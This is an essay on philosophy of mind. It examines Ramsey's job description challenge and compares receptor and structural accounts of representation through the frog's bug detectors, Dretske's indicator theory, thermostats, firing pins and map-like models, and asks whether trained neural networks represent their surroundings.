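# Structural and receptor representations, and whether neural networks represent their environment

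## What a state must do to count as a representation

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a portrait stands for its sitter or a word for a thing. Cognitive scientists also apply the term to states inside brains and computers. For instance, they explain how a rat finds its way home by supposing that something in its brain stands for the layout of its surroundings. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, calls representation the most important explanatory notion in current research on the mind, and complains that nobody agrees on what it is.

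A thermostat and a road map illustrate the disagreement. An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together, which bends as the room cools until it closes an electrical circuit and turns on the furnace. A road map shows towns in roughly the same arrangement as the towns themselves, and a driver can use it to plan a trip while far from the roads. Nearly everyone agrees that the map represents something. It is less clear whether the strip does. Its bend varies reliably with the temperature, and an engineer put the strip there for that reason, but one might still think that it merely reacts to the temperature and passes the effect along. Much of the argument about brains and artificial networks is over whether their internal states are more like the strip or the map, and whether there is a real difference between the two.

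The *vehicle* is the physical thing that does the representing, such as the inked paper of a map or, in a brain, perhaps a pattern of neural activity. The *target* is what the vehicle is about, which for the map is a stretch of country. The *content* is how the target has to be for the representation to be accurate. If the map shows a bridge across the river by the mill, part of its content is that there is a bridge there. A representation misrepresents its target when the target doesn't match the content, as would happen if a flood had carried the bridge away.

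### Content and function

*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) raises two questions about any supposed representation. The function question is what makes the state function as a representation at all. The content question is what gives it its particular content, assuming it does function as one.

The question of what gives a state its content is easy to confuse with the question of what makes it function as a representation. Ramsey separates them using the example of a compass in "Demands on a representational theory", the opening chapter of his book. The needle's position depends, by a law of nature, on the direction of magnetic north. That dependence explains why the position means north, but not why the needle serves as a representation. It serves as one because somebody reads it to find out which way they are facing, and a person could understand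 the magnetism without knowing that compasses do this.

Philosophers of mind have mostly worked on the content question. Some ground content in causal links to the world, some in evolutionary function, and some in the part a state plays among other states. Ramsey thinks the function question is much more urgent for a working scientist. Researchers can admit to not knowing how a state gets its content, provided they can explain what the state does as a representation. Without that explanation, they have no reason yet to think their theory is about representations at all.

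Ruth Millikan's account of content shows what can go wrong. On her view, as Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, reports it, a rush of adrenaline represents situations that call for strenuous activity, because it has the biological function of readying the body for them. Morgan doesn't see why readying the body should count as a representational function any more than filtering blood does. A theory that was built to say *what* states represent has ended up deciding *which* states represent, and it has let in too many. (Ramsey makes a similar complaint, though he allows that Millikan's account is complex and that on some readings it escapes.)

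### The job description challenge

The remark about filtering blood refers to a story Morgan tells to introduce the function question. A physiologist announces that kidneys use representations to filter blood. Asked how, the physiologist describes nephrons, the kidney's filtering units, and antidiuretic hormone, which regulates how much water the body keeps. This may be an excellent explanation of how kidneys filter blood, but it gives the listener no reason to call any part of the process a representation, and the physiologist could drop the word without weakening the explanation.

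Ramsey's *job description challenge* requires a theorist to show, in mechanistic terms, that a state functions as a representation inside the system that uses it. He illustrates the challenge with a biologist who posits a pump in some organ but, when asked what it does, answers that it absorbs a chemical. Since pumps move things from one place to another, the biologist has actually described a sponge.

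Scientists are free to define technical terms as they like. The psychologist H. L. Roitblat once defined a representation as any internal change that experience causes, and concluded, reasonably given that definition, that the existence of representations was hardly worth arguing about. Ramsey gives two reasons why scientists should still care what counts as a representation. First, a theory can call things representations and explain a lot without their representing anything. He imagines a "representational theory of disease" whose representations are just viruses and bacteria doing what they ordinarily do. Second, people who posit inner representations usually expect them to explain mistakes, for example by saying that an animal went wrong because it represented the world wrongly. They aren't entitled to that explanation if the state in question can't be wrong.

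A state has to do something that people can recognise as representing. Ramsey doubts that a precise definition will settle what that is, because he takes the ordinary notion to be a loose cluster of notions with no common essence. He considers a definition from Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, under which X designates Y relative to a process if, when the process takes X as input, its behaviour depends on Y. This definition is too broad, since it implies that a cold beer designates Ramsey's lunch just because how he digests the beer depends on what he has already eaten.

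He looks for central features instead of a definition. He lists two for mental representations, intentionality (aboutness) and causality, and discusses error under intentionality. Morgan divides the same material into three marks, which makes it easier to use.

1. A representation is about something: an object, a property, a state of affairs.
2. It can be in error. What it is about need not be as the representation has it, and need not even exist, since people have thoughts about unicorns.
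3. Its content bears on what it causes. Someone who represents an approaching figure as a friend says hello, and someone who represents the same figure as an enemy does something else.

The third mark is the most important, as Sprevak (2011) observes in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*. If a state's content plays no role, there is no reason to call the state a representation rather than a causal relay with the same effects. This mark is also the hardest to state properly, because on several theories content consists in a state's history or its relations to distant things, and neither of those can exert a force inside the skull. Ramsey deliberately leaves "relevant" vague. Sprevak takes it to mean that the content must matter either to how the system works or to the best explanation of how it works, and the second condition is easier to satisfy. For example, the match between a map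 and the roads explains why a driver who follows the map arrives, even though the match exerts no force on the steering wheel.

A theorist also cannot meet the challenge by appealing to an interpreter inside the head. Maps and compasses function as representations because people interpret them, but nobody sits inside the head to interpret what is there. An inner reader would need beliefs, goals and understanding of its own, which are what the theory set out to explain. Daniel Dennett, whom Ramsey quotes, argued that nothing is a representation except to some user, so psychology needs inner users (*homunculi*, little people), yet a psychology with homunculi is circular or regresses forever. He thought this could be avoided by breaking the inner user down into simpler and simpler parts until the remaining parts require no understanding. Anyone who takes this approach must describe the user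 of an inner representation as a mechanism, usually called a *consumer*, which is the downstream process that takes a vehicle as input and acts on it.

Ward's Goldilocks Constraint requires a theory of representation to avoid two faults. One is to say that the brain "interprets" its states, which keeps the notion of representation but explains nothing. The other is to say that a state represents whatever triggers it, which explains something but makes representations so common that finding one is no longer interesting. Ramsey asks whether describing a given part of a system as a representation explains something that a purely physical description leaves out. Being able to describe a system in representational terms is not enough, because any system can be described that way. We could say that a rock sits still because it believes that it ought to. We can also describe any system in purely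 physical terms, even one that does contain representations.

### Meeting the challenge by analogy

Without a definition, a theorist can argue from cases. In *Predictive coding and representationalism*, Gładziejewski (2015) gives the name "compare-to-prototype strategy" to a method that Ramsey often uses. The theorist starts with something that everyone already counts as a representation, such as a map, works out what it does for its users that makes it one, and then checks whether the inner state does a similar enough job. According to Gładziejewski, the map's relevant functions include guiding action, being usable away from the terrain, and letting its user discover that it is wrong.

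The choice of prototype matters a great deal. A fuel gauge is as good an everyday representation as a map, and many brain cells respond to their preferred stimulus about as reliably as the gauge responds to the level in the tank. But the gauge's function is to inform a driver. Ramsey thinks that without the driver, the gauge is just a link in a causal chain, whereas a mechanism could still use a map-like structure as a map without anyone reading it. Much of his later argument depends on this claim, which his critics have attacked.

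Some philosophers reject the premise of the challenge. Ward cites Robert Rupert, who holds that representation is a theoretical posit and needn't match the ordinary notion at all. Rupert has a point, since physicists' notion of work leaves out much of what people call work, and this isn't considered a flaw in physics. Gładziejewski partly agrees. He thinks resemblance to a familiar prototype is enough to meet the challenge but isn't necessary, and that inner representations may have properties that no map has. Ramsey too accepts technical notions so long as they overlap enough with the ordinary one, and he admits that "enough" is a judgement call. His case seems strongest against people who loosen the notion until almost any inner state qualifies, but still explain behaviour as though such a state could be true or false.

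### Symbols and networks

Ramsey puts the challenge to two families of theory. *Classical* theories treat thinking as computation over symbols. A symbol is a discrete item in memory that the system can copy, compare and combine with others, using rules that depend only on the symbol's form. Suppose a program stores "road A–B" and "road B–C", and has a rule for joining two entries that share a letter. It will produce "route A–C", and no step requires understanding what a road is. Newell's SOAR, a model of human problem-solving, belongs to this family.

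Morgan notes that *connectionist* can refer narrowly to a 1980s research programme that simulated psychological abilities with simple artificial networks, or broadly to any theory on which signals pass through a network of nodes whose connections change with experience. The broad sense is the useful one here.

An artificial neural network is made up of *units*, each of which holds a number, its *activation*. Connections run between the units, and every connection has a *weight*, a further number that fixes how strongly one unit affects the next and whether it pushes the next unit's activation up or down. To get its own activation, a unit multiplies each incoming activation x by the weight w on that connection, adds up the results together with a constant b, and puts the total through a fixed function f:

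activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the incoming activations are 1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.8 and −0.4, and b is zero, the total is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the unit's activation is also 0.6.

Units are arranged in *layers*. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, the output layer holds the answer, and the layers in between are the *hidden* layers. A layer's *activation pattern* is the list of its units' activations at a given moment. A layer of three units might have the pattern (0.6, 0, 0.9), and one can treat those numbers as the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional space. This space is the layer's *activation space*. It has one dimension per unit, so a layer of a thousand units has a thousand-dimensional activation space. Every photograph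 that goes into the network produces a point in this space.

The weights usually start out random, so at first the answers are worthless. *Training* improves them. A training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and computes a number E that measures the error. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much E would change if each weight changed slightly (the procedure is called backpropagation), and shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes E smaller:

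new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Over many repetitions, the network becomes good at the task.

The vehicle in a network could be the activation patterns, which change with the input, or the weights, which stay fixed after training. Nobody decided what either should stand for. The programmer who typed "road A–B" had roads in mind, whereas training gives a hidden unit whatever weights reduce the error. When researchers say that such a unit represents something, they are making a claim about how the network works, and the claim needs support. Ramsey was a graduate student at San Diego in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were developing connectionist models. He used to ask how exactly the units and connections were supposed to function as representations, and often got a shrug and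 the reply "what else could they be doing?"

He eventually concluded that classical theories mostly meet the challenge but that connectionist and neuroscientific theories mostly do not. In his view, most of what connectionists and neuroscientists call representations are receptors, states that respond reliably to something and pass the effect on, rather than structural representations, which work as internal models. Today's AI systems are trained connectionist networks, so if he is right, a researcher who finds a unit or pattern that responds reliably to some feature of the world has not yet shown that the network represents that feature, let alone that it contains a model of the world.

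## Receptors: states that respond reliably to something

The best-known receptors are nerve cells in the frog's eye. Frogs hunt by sight, and they will starve among food that doesn't move, yet leap at almost any small thing that moves like an insect, including a dangled scrap of meat. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) studied what the eye sends to the brain. They recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while using a magnet to move objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the frog. Earlier researchers had mostly used small spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues also tried the kinds of things a frog would want to eat or escape from.

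The researchers sorted the fibres into four main groups. Three respond to sharp edges, moving edges and dimming respectively. The fourth, which they called convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects with curved or pointed outlines. Each fibre covers its own patch of the visual field. When the patch was about 7 degrees across, a dark square 8 degrees wide got a good response if it entered corner first, but none if it entered edge first. The researchers then waved a large colour photograph in front of the eye, showing flowers and grass as a frog would see them. The convexity detectors did not respond. They responded very well when a fly-sized object moved across the picture, but not when the object was fixed to the picture and the two moved together. The researchers admitted that they had been tempted to call these cells "bug perceivers" (the remark also appears in NYU's *Perception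 Lecture Notes*).

Neuroscientists have described many other cells in the same way. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges, and later researchers reported cells that respond to faces, or when the animal is in a particular place. It is natural to say that such cells represent bugs, edges, faces and places. Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, calls the idea behind this the receptor notion, and notes that neuroscientists often call the same sort of state a detector. Philosophers also call it an indicator. Biologists call the rods and cones of the eye receptors too, but in a different sense. Ward quotes Ramsey's description of the reasoning, which is that if some condition regularly and reliably activates a structure, the structure must have the job of representing that condition.

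Morgan observes that responding reliably to something can't be enough to represent it, because a shattered window would then represent the rock that broke it. The frog's cell must differ from the window in some further way to count as a representation.

### Dretske's account

The philosopher Fred Dretske made the best-known attempt to say what that is. In his theory, a state must *indicate* a condition, and a system must have *recruited* the state because it indicates that condition.

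Let V stand for the vehicle's being in a certain state, such as the frog's cell firing, and let T stand for a condition in the world, such as a fly's being in front of the frog. According to Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Dretske's original definition was that V indicates T if and only if

P(T given V) = 1

This means that whenever the cell fires, a fly is certain to be there. An example with invented figures shows what is wrong with this. Suppose we watch a frog at a thousand separate moments while somebody nearby rolls small dark pellets around, and the cell can't tell a pellet from a fly.

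| In front of the frog | Moments | Moments when the cell fires |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | 80 | 80 |
| A pellet | 20 | 20 |
| Neither | 900 | 0 |

The cell fires 100 times, 80 of them with a fly present and 20 with a pellet. P(fly given firing) is therefore 0.8 and P(pellet given firing) is 0.2, so the cell indicates neither flies nor pellets. But P(fly or pellet given firing) is 1. Of the listed candidates, the cell indicates only the disjunction, fly-or-pellet, so that is its content if we take its content to be what it indicates.

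Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. "Fly-or-pellet" is an odd thing to represent, and it also leaves no room for error. When the frog snaps at a pellet, we want to be able to say that something in it misrepresented the world. But if the cell's content is fly-or-pellet, the cell represented the pellet correctly, and it would do the same for anything else that set it off. No state that satisfies the strict definition can misrepresent anything, because a probability of 1 means that V doesn't occur without T.

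Dretske later relaxed the definition. On the new version, V indicates T if V makes T more likely than it would otherwise be:

P(T given V) > P(T)

T must also belong to a set of conditions, here flies and pellets, at least one of which is certain to hold when V occurs. There is a fly at 80 of the thousand moments, so P(fly) is 0.08, rising to 0.8 when the cell fires. The cell therefore indicates flies, even though one in five of its firings is a response to something else. But it also indicates pellets, whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.2. The relaxed definition allows for error, but it doesn't determine which of the cell's responses are errors.

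According to Dretske, a state has the function of indicating T if the system recruited it, and gave it its present effects, because it indicates T. Natural selection, learning or a human designer can do the recruiting. In the frog's case, suppose that flies are food and pellets are not. Ancestral frogs in which these cells drove the tongue did well because they caught flies. If there had been only pellets, the same wiring would have used energy and brought in no food. So the cells are connected to the tongue because their firing correlates with flies, and when they fire at a pellet, they misrepresent it as a fly.

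One might reply that selection favoured cells that fire at small dark moving things, since most of those in the ancestral pond were flies. That description fits the frog's history just as well, and it implies that the cell makes no mistake when it fires at a pellet. Dretske's answer, which Morgan quotes, is to look at the movements the state produces and ask what their success depends on. A strike succeeds only if it catches something edible, so being small and dark isn't enough. This seems to me a reasonable way to rule out pellets, though it doesn't settle whether the cell represents a fly or just frog food.

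One attraction of the theory is that it explains how what a state is about could affect what it does, as any theory of representation must. The cell drives the tongue because of what it indicates. Another attraction is that the theory doesn't let us infer a state's content from its responses alone. Morgan describes a network that Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained in 1988 to work out an object's shape from its shading. Some of its units came to respond much like the edge cells of the visual cortex, but their role in the network seemed to be extracting the curvature of surfaces. If training is what recruits a unit, then on Dretske's theory these units have the function of indicating curvature, however well they respond to edges.

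### Ramsey's argument against receptors

Ramsey thinks that a state can meet both of Dretske's conditions and still not be a representation. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A state is a representation only if it functions as one, so that its content matters to what it does or to the best explanation of what it does.
2. A system can make use of a state because it responds reliably to something, without using it as a representation.
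3. Dretske's conditions require only that the system make use of the state because it responds reliably to something.
4. For the receptors found in brains and networks, the reliable response does all the explaining, and talk of content adds nothing.
5. So receptors are not representations.

The first premise is again the job description challenge. The claim that a reliable response can be used in two ways rests on an example about a tree. Suppose you plant a tree where it will shade your porch at a certain time of day. You chose the spot by relying on the fact that the shadow's position depends on the sun's, but you aren't using the shadow to find out anything about the sun. You would be if you treated the tree as a sundial and read the time from its shadow. The shadow depends on the sun in the same way in both cases, but the tree represents something only when it is used as a sundial.

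I think the example does show that there are two ways of exploiting a dependence. It is less helpful for understanding how they would differ inside a brain, because the sundial has a person to read it and a brain cell doesn't. Morgan also objects that Ramsey has overlooked Dretske's requirement that the system use the state to produce movements whose success depends on what the state indicates. Someone sitting in the shade is just staying cool, and isn't trying to do anything about the position of the sun. If that's right, the shade tree doesn't meet Dretske's conditions and so can't be a counterexample to them.

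Machines make better counterexamples, since they have no reader inside them. A thermostat's engineer chose the metal strip because it responds to cold, and turning on the furnace is a success only if the room is cold. As far as I can see, the strip meets all of Dretske's conditions. Yet we can explain how the furnace comes on without saying that the strip represents the temperature. Morgan makes the same point with an automatic tap, in which an infrared sensor turns on the water when hands come near. The handle of an ordinary tap does the same job, and nobody would say that the handle represents hands.

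The firing pin of a gun is the most quoted of these examples. When somebody pulls the trigger, the pin moves forward and sets off the cartridge. Facchin puts this in Dretske's terms:

P(trigger pulled given pin touching the bullet) > P(trigger pulled)

Facchin adds that guns have firing pins because of this relation, since it lets us control when to shoot. So the pin indicates that somebody has pulled the trigger, and gunmakers recruited it because it does. The link with the trigger must be at least part of their reason, even if one objects that they put the pin there to strike the cartridge and don't care what its position indicates, because a pin that struck at random would be no use to them. The thermostat is a clearer case, since its strip is used because it is sensitive to temperature.

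Ramsey concludes that the states neuroscientists and connectionists call receptors are better described as relay circuits or causal mediators. He thinks we could drop the talk of information and content from accounts of these states and still explain everything we explained before.

### The worry that almost everything represents

A supporter of Dretske's theory could accept that the thermostat strip and the firing pin are representations. This leads to what Facchin calls *panrepresentationalism*, the view that anything that reliably coordinates with conditions in its surroundings represents those conditions.

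How many things count as representations depends on the version of the receptor notion. If reliable response is enough, then smoke represents fire, and sea level represents the position of the moon. Dretske's recruitment condition rules those out, because nothing recruited the smoke or the sea. It still lets in smoke alarms, spark plugs and much of the body's chemistry, including many immune states that natural selection favoured because they respond to infection. On Dretske's account, then, a great many things that have nothing to do with minds would represent, though "almost everything" is an exaggeration.

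Facchin describes three bad consequences. If nearly any well-connected part counts as a representation, the theory fails to distinguish representations from other things. A notion that covers firing pins also isn't especially psychological, though psychologists were supposed to be using it to explain minds. And it doesn't explain much, because we understood thermostats before anyone called the strip a representation. Ramsey, whom Ward quotes, complains that the claim that thinking involves representations would become the "remarkably boring thesis" that thinking involves states triggered by specific conditions.

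This worry applies only to states that are supposed to have content without anyone interpreting them, as brain states must. Other representations get their content from an interpreter, who with enough ingenuity can make anything stand for anything. For example, a detective may infer from a cigarette end at a murder scene that the murderer smokes, and Facchin has no objection to calling the cigarette end a representation for that reason.

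Some philosophers accept the consequence. Marc Artiga argues that the detectors in animals, plants and bacteria are genuine representations. His examples include the Venus flytrap, whose leaves close on an insect that touches the small hairs inside them, and a mosquito that finds people by their heat, the carbon dioxide they give off, and the lactic acid and ammonia in their sweat. This position is consistent, and biologists may even find the broad notion useful. But anyone who holds it has to give up the idea that finding representations in a brain or a network by itself shows something about how it thinks.

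### What follows from the examples

Morgan and Sprevak both point out that Ramsey's conclusion doesn't follow from his examples, even if we accept them. The thermostat shows that being a receptor isn't enough to make something a representation, but this doesn't mean that no receptor is a representation. Being printed on paper isn't enough to make something a banknote either, yet some things printed on paper are banknotes. Likewise, a receptor might be a representation because of something else that is true of it.

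Morgan gives the example of the fruit fly, whose brain contains neurons that respond to temperature and allow it to avoid extreme heat. This resembles the case of the tree, since the fly exploits the neurons' dependence on temperature to stay cool, but the neurons could also be informing the fly about where the heat is coming from. Similarly, if I read a weather report only to decide whether to carry an umbrella, it still tells me how likely it is to rain. Morgan concludes only that Ramsey's argument gives us no strong reason to deny that the fly's neurons represent anything, and says this is no reason to think that they do.

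A lot therefore depends on the premise that the reliable response does all the explaining, which Sprevak denies. He argues that when we explain how somebody reasons successfully about the edges in front of them, we typically assume that activity in their visual cortex represents those edges. That assumption helps explain why reasoning based on the activity succeeds in the world. On this view, a receptor on its own may be just a relay, but it can count as a representation because of its role in the wider explanation. Sprevak adds that Ramsey should have been well placed to see this, since Ramsey himself distinguishes the content question from the function question. The receptor notion might be a good answer to the content question even if it is a poor answer to the function question.

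I think Sprevak is right that the argument leaves this open, but his reply depends heavily on the word "reasoning". We can also explain why a house stays comfortable by pointing out that the bend of a thermostat's strip matches the temperature of the room. If explaining success were enough, the thermostat would again count as representing the temperature. Sprevak's example seems to differ because the person draws conclusions from the activity. We would need to say in mechanistic terms what drawing conclusions involves, and then check whether the cells feed into any such process.

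That leaves the burden of proof roughly where Ramsey wanted it, on whoever claims to have found a representation. But Ramsey can't conclude from a reliable response alone that a state is a mere relay. Both sides need to know what the rest of the system does with the response.

### Restricting the notion to organisms

Mikio Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* defends the scientists against Ramsey, who says they rely on a notion of representation under which firing pins represent. Neuroscientists don't say that firing pins represent anything, and Akagi takes this as evidence that they rely on some other notion. Akagi proposes that they apply the receptor notion only to things they see as organisms.

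Seeing something as an organism, in Akagi's sense, means attributing goals and behaviour to it, and believing that the behaviour promotes the goals and that mechanisms inside the thing produce the behaviour. It doesn't have to be alive. Akagi's example is Herbert, a robot from the 1980s that wandered around a laboratory at MIT collecting empty soda cans. Most people can see Herbert as trying to pick up cans and avoid obstacles, even if they don't think that it literally wants anything. Akagi then says that a state represents a condition if

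- the condition regularly and reliably causes the state, and
- the state plays a functional role in a mechanism that produces the behaviour of an organism.

This account handles the frog rather well. Frogs eat flies and have no use for pellets, so we describe the cell in terms of flies because that description connects it with the frog's goals. Akagi compares this with the way we describe actions. A man flips a switch to turn on the light and also alerts a prowler outside, but he didn't flip it *in order to* alert the prowler. Similarly, edge cells fire to pick out the boundaries of things, not to use up glucose, though firing also uses glucose. On Akagi's view, scientists talk of representation to mark these privileged descriptions. The firing pin doesn't count as a representation because hardly anybody sees a gun as having goals and behaviour of its own.

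The proposal is vague about what can count as an organism. Akagi admits that the conditions about goals and behaviour are fairly loose, and that people differ in what they will attribute goals to. The thermostat is an awkward case because it isn't much of a stretch to say that it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees and turns on the furnace to do so. Anyone who sees it that way should, by Akagi's conditions, say that the strip represents the temperature. Akagi also accepts that representations will be common and that many of them will function as what Ramsey calls causal relays.

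The proposal is about when scientists *call* something a representation, which is a deeper problem, at least for anyone who wants to answer Ramsey's original question. Akagi says this openly, and doesn't claim to have shown which states really are representations. Suppose that a relay in a frog and a relay in a gun did exactly the same thing. Scientists would say that the frog's relay represents something and the gun's doesn't. Akagi explains this difference by how scientists see frogs and guns, but doesn't identify any job that only the frog's relay does.

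### States that direct action

The frog's cell, the edge cells and the thermostat strip are all supposed to represent how things are. Ward instead considers states that shape what a system does, which he calls directive states. Neuroscientists call many of these representations too, for example when they speak of motor commands. Ward asks what it takes for a directive state to represent something.

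The counterpart of a receptor here is a *trigger*, a state that reliably causes a specific behaviour. The heart's contractions are a trigger because they reliably send oxygen around the body, but it would be strange to say that they represent a command to distribute oxygen. Another trigger is the firing of a motoneuron, a nerve cell that runs from the spinal cord to a muscle and makes it contract.

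Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours in different circumstances. For example, some states in the premotor cortex, a brain region involved in planning movements, lead a monkey to grasp an object. The monkey uses different fingers or a different arm movement depending on the object's shape and where the hand starts. Saying that the state represents grasping helps explain how the monkey manages to grasp things under all these conditions. The state doesn't need to have produced different movements already, as long as it would do so if, say, something blocked the arm. But its contribution must be specific to the outcome. The brain states that keep us balanced help us throw a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because they help with nearly everything else as well.

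The motoneuron fails this test because it has only one way to make the muscle contract. I think the thermostat strip and the firing pin fail it too. The strip can warm the room only by closing the circuit, and the pin can fire the gun only by striking the cartridge. Unlike Akagi's proposal, the test depends on what the state does, not on whether we see the machine as an organism.

Receptors might still represent something. The strip, for example, might represent the temperature even though it doesn't represent a command to heat the room. Ward takes no side on whether receptors represent, but thinks that both kinds of representation help a system keep something constant while other things vary. A state that represents how things are would do this by staying the same when the same object appears at a different distance or in a different light.

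It is hard to decide how much variation is enough. A heart can beat 80 times a minute or 90. If those are different behaviours, then the heart has more than one way of moving oxygen around the body, and it is a representation on Ward's account after all. The same goes for a motoneuron, which meets its muscle at many separate points and could cause a contraction through different sets of them. The problem also arises for receptors. Lettvin and colleagues found that the frog's convexity detectors responded in much the same way when the light was made about 300 times dimmer. If each level of light is a different stimulus, the cells already keep something constant, and we would have to decide whether it is the right sort of thing.

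Ward suggests two possible solutions and doesn't claim that either is free of problems. One is to distinguish behaviours according to the explanatory context. For example, a physiologist usually has no reason to care which of its contact points a motoneuron uses. But then whether a state is a representation depends on what we are trying to explain. The other is to count two behaviours as different only when the consumer treats them differently. This risks being circular if we need to know how the consumer responds to identify the behaviours.

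Ward's account also has the drawback of ruling out much ordinary scientific talk. Neuroscientists speak of motor commands and goals in systems that have nothing like the flexibility of a monkey's grasp, and on this account they are wrong to do so. Ward accepts this because neuroscientists themselves are often unsure when to call a pattern of brain activity a representation.

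## Structural representations: internal relations that match the world

On a road map, the distances between the dots match the distances between the towns, so a driver can measure the map to learn how far apart the towns are. A *structural representation*, which Ramsey calls an S-representation, is something whose internal relations preserve relations in its target, and which a system uses because they do. Ramsey thinks that in classical theories, symbols play this role because they are the elements of a model, so each must stand in for some element of what the model represents.

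### From Craik's model to surrogative reasoning

Morgan finds an early form of the idea in Aristotle, who compared the mind to wax that takes the shape of a signet ring. The most influential modern version comes from *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), by the psychologist Kenneth Craik. Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of the world in its head. The organism could then try out actions on the model, choose the best, and prepare for situations before they arose. Such a model needn't look like the thing it models. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that works like a tide in certain respects. Psychologists in 1943 had little idea what could run a model inside a head. They later found an answer in computers, since a program can work on symbols without understanding them.

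An old objection to the view that thoughts resemble things is that a mental image of an orange isn't orange. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the relations among representations resemble the relations among the things represented. Philosophers call this second-order resemblance, and it avoids the objection. The brain state for an orange doesn't have to be orange or round, but it might be more like the state for a tangerine than like the state for a banana.

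According to the philosopher Chris Swoyer, in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991), this sort of resemblance lets us reason directly about the representation and draw conclusions about the thing it depicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives the example of a cardboard model of a palace, from which we can learn the building's layout and proportions, as we couldn't by studying the word "palace". The philosopher Robert Cummins claimed in 1994 that sophisticated thought is possible only because the mind can work on something with the same structure as the domain it is thinking about.

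### What it takes for structures to match

Suppose a mill, a bridge, an inn and a church stand along a straight road at 0, 2, 5 and 9 kilometres. An animal living nearby has four brain states, numbered 1 to 4. When one becomes active, it triggers each of the others after a fixed delay.

| Places | Distance (km) | States | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill and bridge | 2 | 1 and 2 | 10 |
| Bridge and inn | 3 | 2 and 3 | 12 |
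| Inn and church | 4 | 3 and 4 | 20 |
| Mill and inn | 5 | 1 and 3 | 21 |
| Bridge and church | 7 | 2 and 4 | 30 |
| Mill and church | 9 | 1 and 4 | 50 |

The delays come in the same order as the distances, though they aren't proportional to them. If we pair state 1 with the mill, state 2 with the bridge and so on, one delay is longer than another exactly when the corresponding distance is longer.

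Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, states the general idea as follows. Let V be a relation between vehicles and H a relation between things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between them if some function f assigns a thing to every vehicle, leaves out none of the things, and satisfies this condition for all vehicles vᵢ and vⱼ:

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

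The relations can also hold among more than two items. In the example they hold among four, because they compare one pair with another:

delay(1, 4) > delay(1, 3) if and only if distance(mill, church) > distance(mill, inn)

Both sides are true here, since 50 is more than 21 and 9 is more than 5.

An *isomorphism* is a one-to-one mapping that preserves the relations, like the pairing of the four states with the four places. A *homomorphism* also preserves the relations, but it may map several items to the same one. If the animal had a fifth state that always became active at the same moment as state 4, with the same delays to the other three, we could map both states to the church and still preserve the order. That mapping would be a homomorphism but not an isomorphism. Morgan's definition is looser than Shea's and also lets the mapping leave out some things in the world, so it would still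 apply if the road had a barn with no matching brain state.

The looser notion suits real representations better. Sprevak points out that a crude map of the United Kingdom can represent the country without being isomorphic to it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, add that maps leave things out on purpose, and that a brain would hardly have the resources to build and run a model as complicated as its surroundings.

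### Two objections to resemblance

In 1968 the philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that resemblance and representation have different logical properties. Resemblance is *symmetric*: if a portrait resembles its sitter, the sitter resembles the portrait. It is also *reflexive*, because everything resembles itself. But the sitter doesn't represent the portrait, and the portrait doesn't represent itself. The objection also applies to isomorphism, which is symmetric and reflexive too. We can read the table from right to left as easily as from left to right, and the four places are isomorphic to themselves.

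According to Morgan, some philosophers reply that the relation we need is homomorphism, which doesn't have to be symmetric. If the animal has five states, for example, no function from the four places can cover them all. This defence is weak, because it would be strange if the animal's states represented the road only when there were more states than places. And if we allow mappings that miss some items, the places can be mapped back to the states after all. Homomorphism also doesn't solve the problem of reflexivity, since anything can be mapped to itself. A more promising reply is that representation requires more than matching, and that something else determines which side represents the other.

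The other objection is that matching structure is far too common. In *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*, Ketland credits it to the mathematician M. H. A. Newman, who raised it in a 1928 review of Bertrand Russell. The four states are an example. Suppose four siblings are 4, 6, 9 and 13 years old. The gaps between their ages are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 years, so the delays match the siblings just as well as they match the road. They also match four trains that leave at 9:00, 9:02, 9:05 and 9:09, and four shelves at suitable heights.

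A match is even easier to find if we can choose any relation between the brain's states. Shea uses the example of macaques that form a dominance hierarchy. If a brain has four states, we can assign one of four macaques to each, in any order, and say that one state "beats" another if its macaque outranks the other's. This relation preserves the hierarchy perfectly under any of the 24 possible assignments, so the match requires only that the brain have four states.

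Requiring the delays to correspond to the distances rules out most of these arbitrary matches, because the six distances are all different and only one of the 24 ways of assigning the states to the four places preserves their order. But it doesn't rule out the siblings or the trains. People's intentions determine what a public map represents. Morgan observes that a map of the New York subway might happen to match the connections between some neurons in your brain, but it still isn't a map of your neurons, because nobody made it or reads it as one. A theory of inner representation can't rely on such a reader, so it has to explain in some other way what a representation is about.

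### What the theory explains, and what the animal does

According to Morgan, Ramsey replies that a representation's target depends on what a theory is trying to explain. If psychologists posit an inner map to explain how a rat gets home, then the map represents the rat's surroundings, even if some stars in Andromeda are arranged in the same way. Morgan finds this puzzling because it seems to make content depend on the observer. Rats' maps would not have been about anything definite until scientists studied rats. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski note that the appeal to explanation is also compatible with treating representations as a useful fiction.

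Ramsey can be read more charitably. Rats were finding their way home long before anybody asked how, so the scientist's question picks out something that already existed. If the rat's ability fixes the target, the target doesn't depend on an observer. But we then need to explain how an ability can fix a target, and pointing to the scientist's question doesn't do that.

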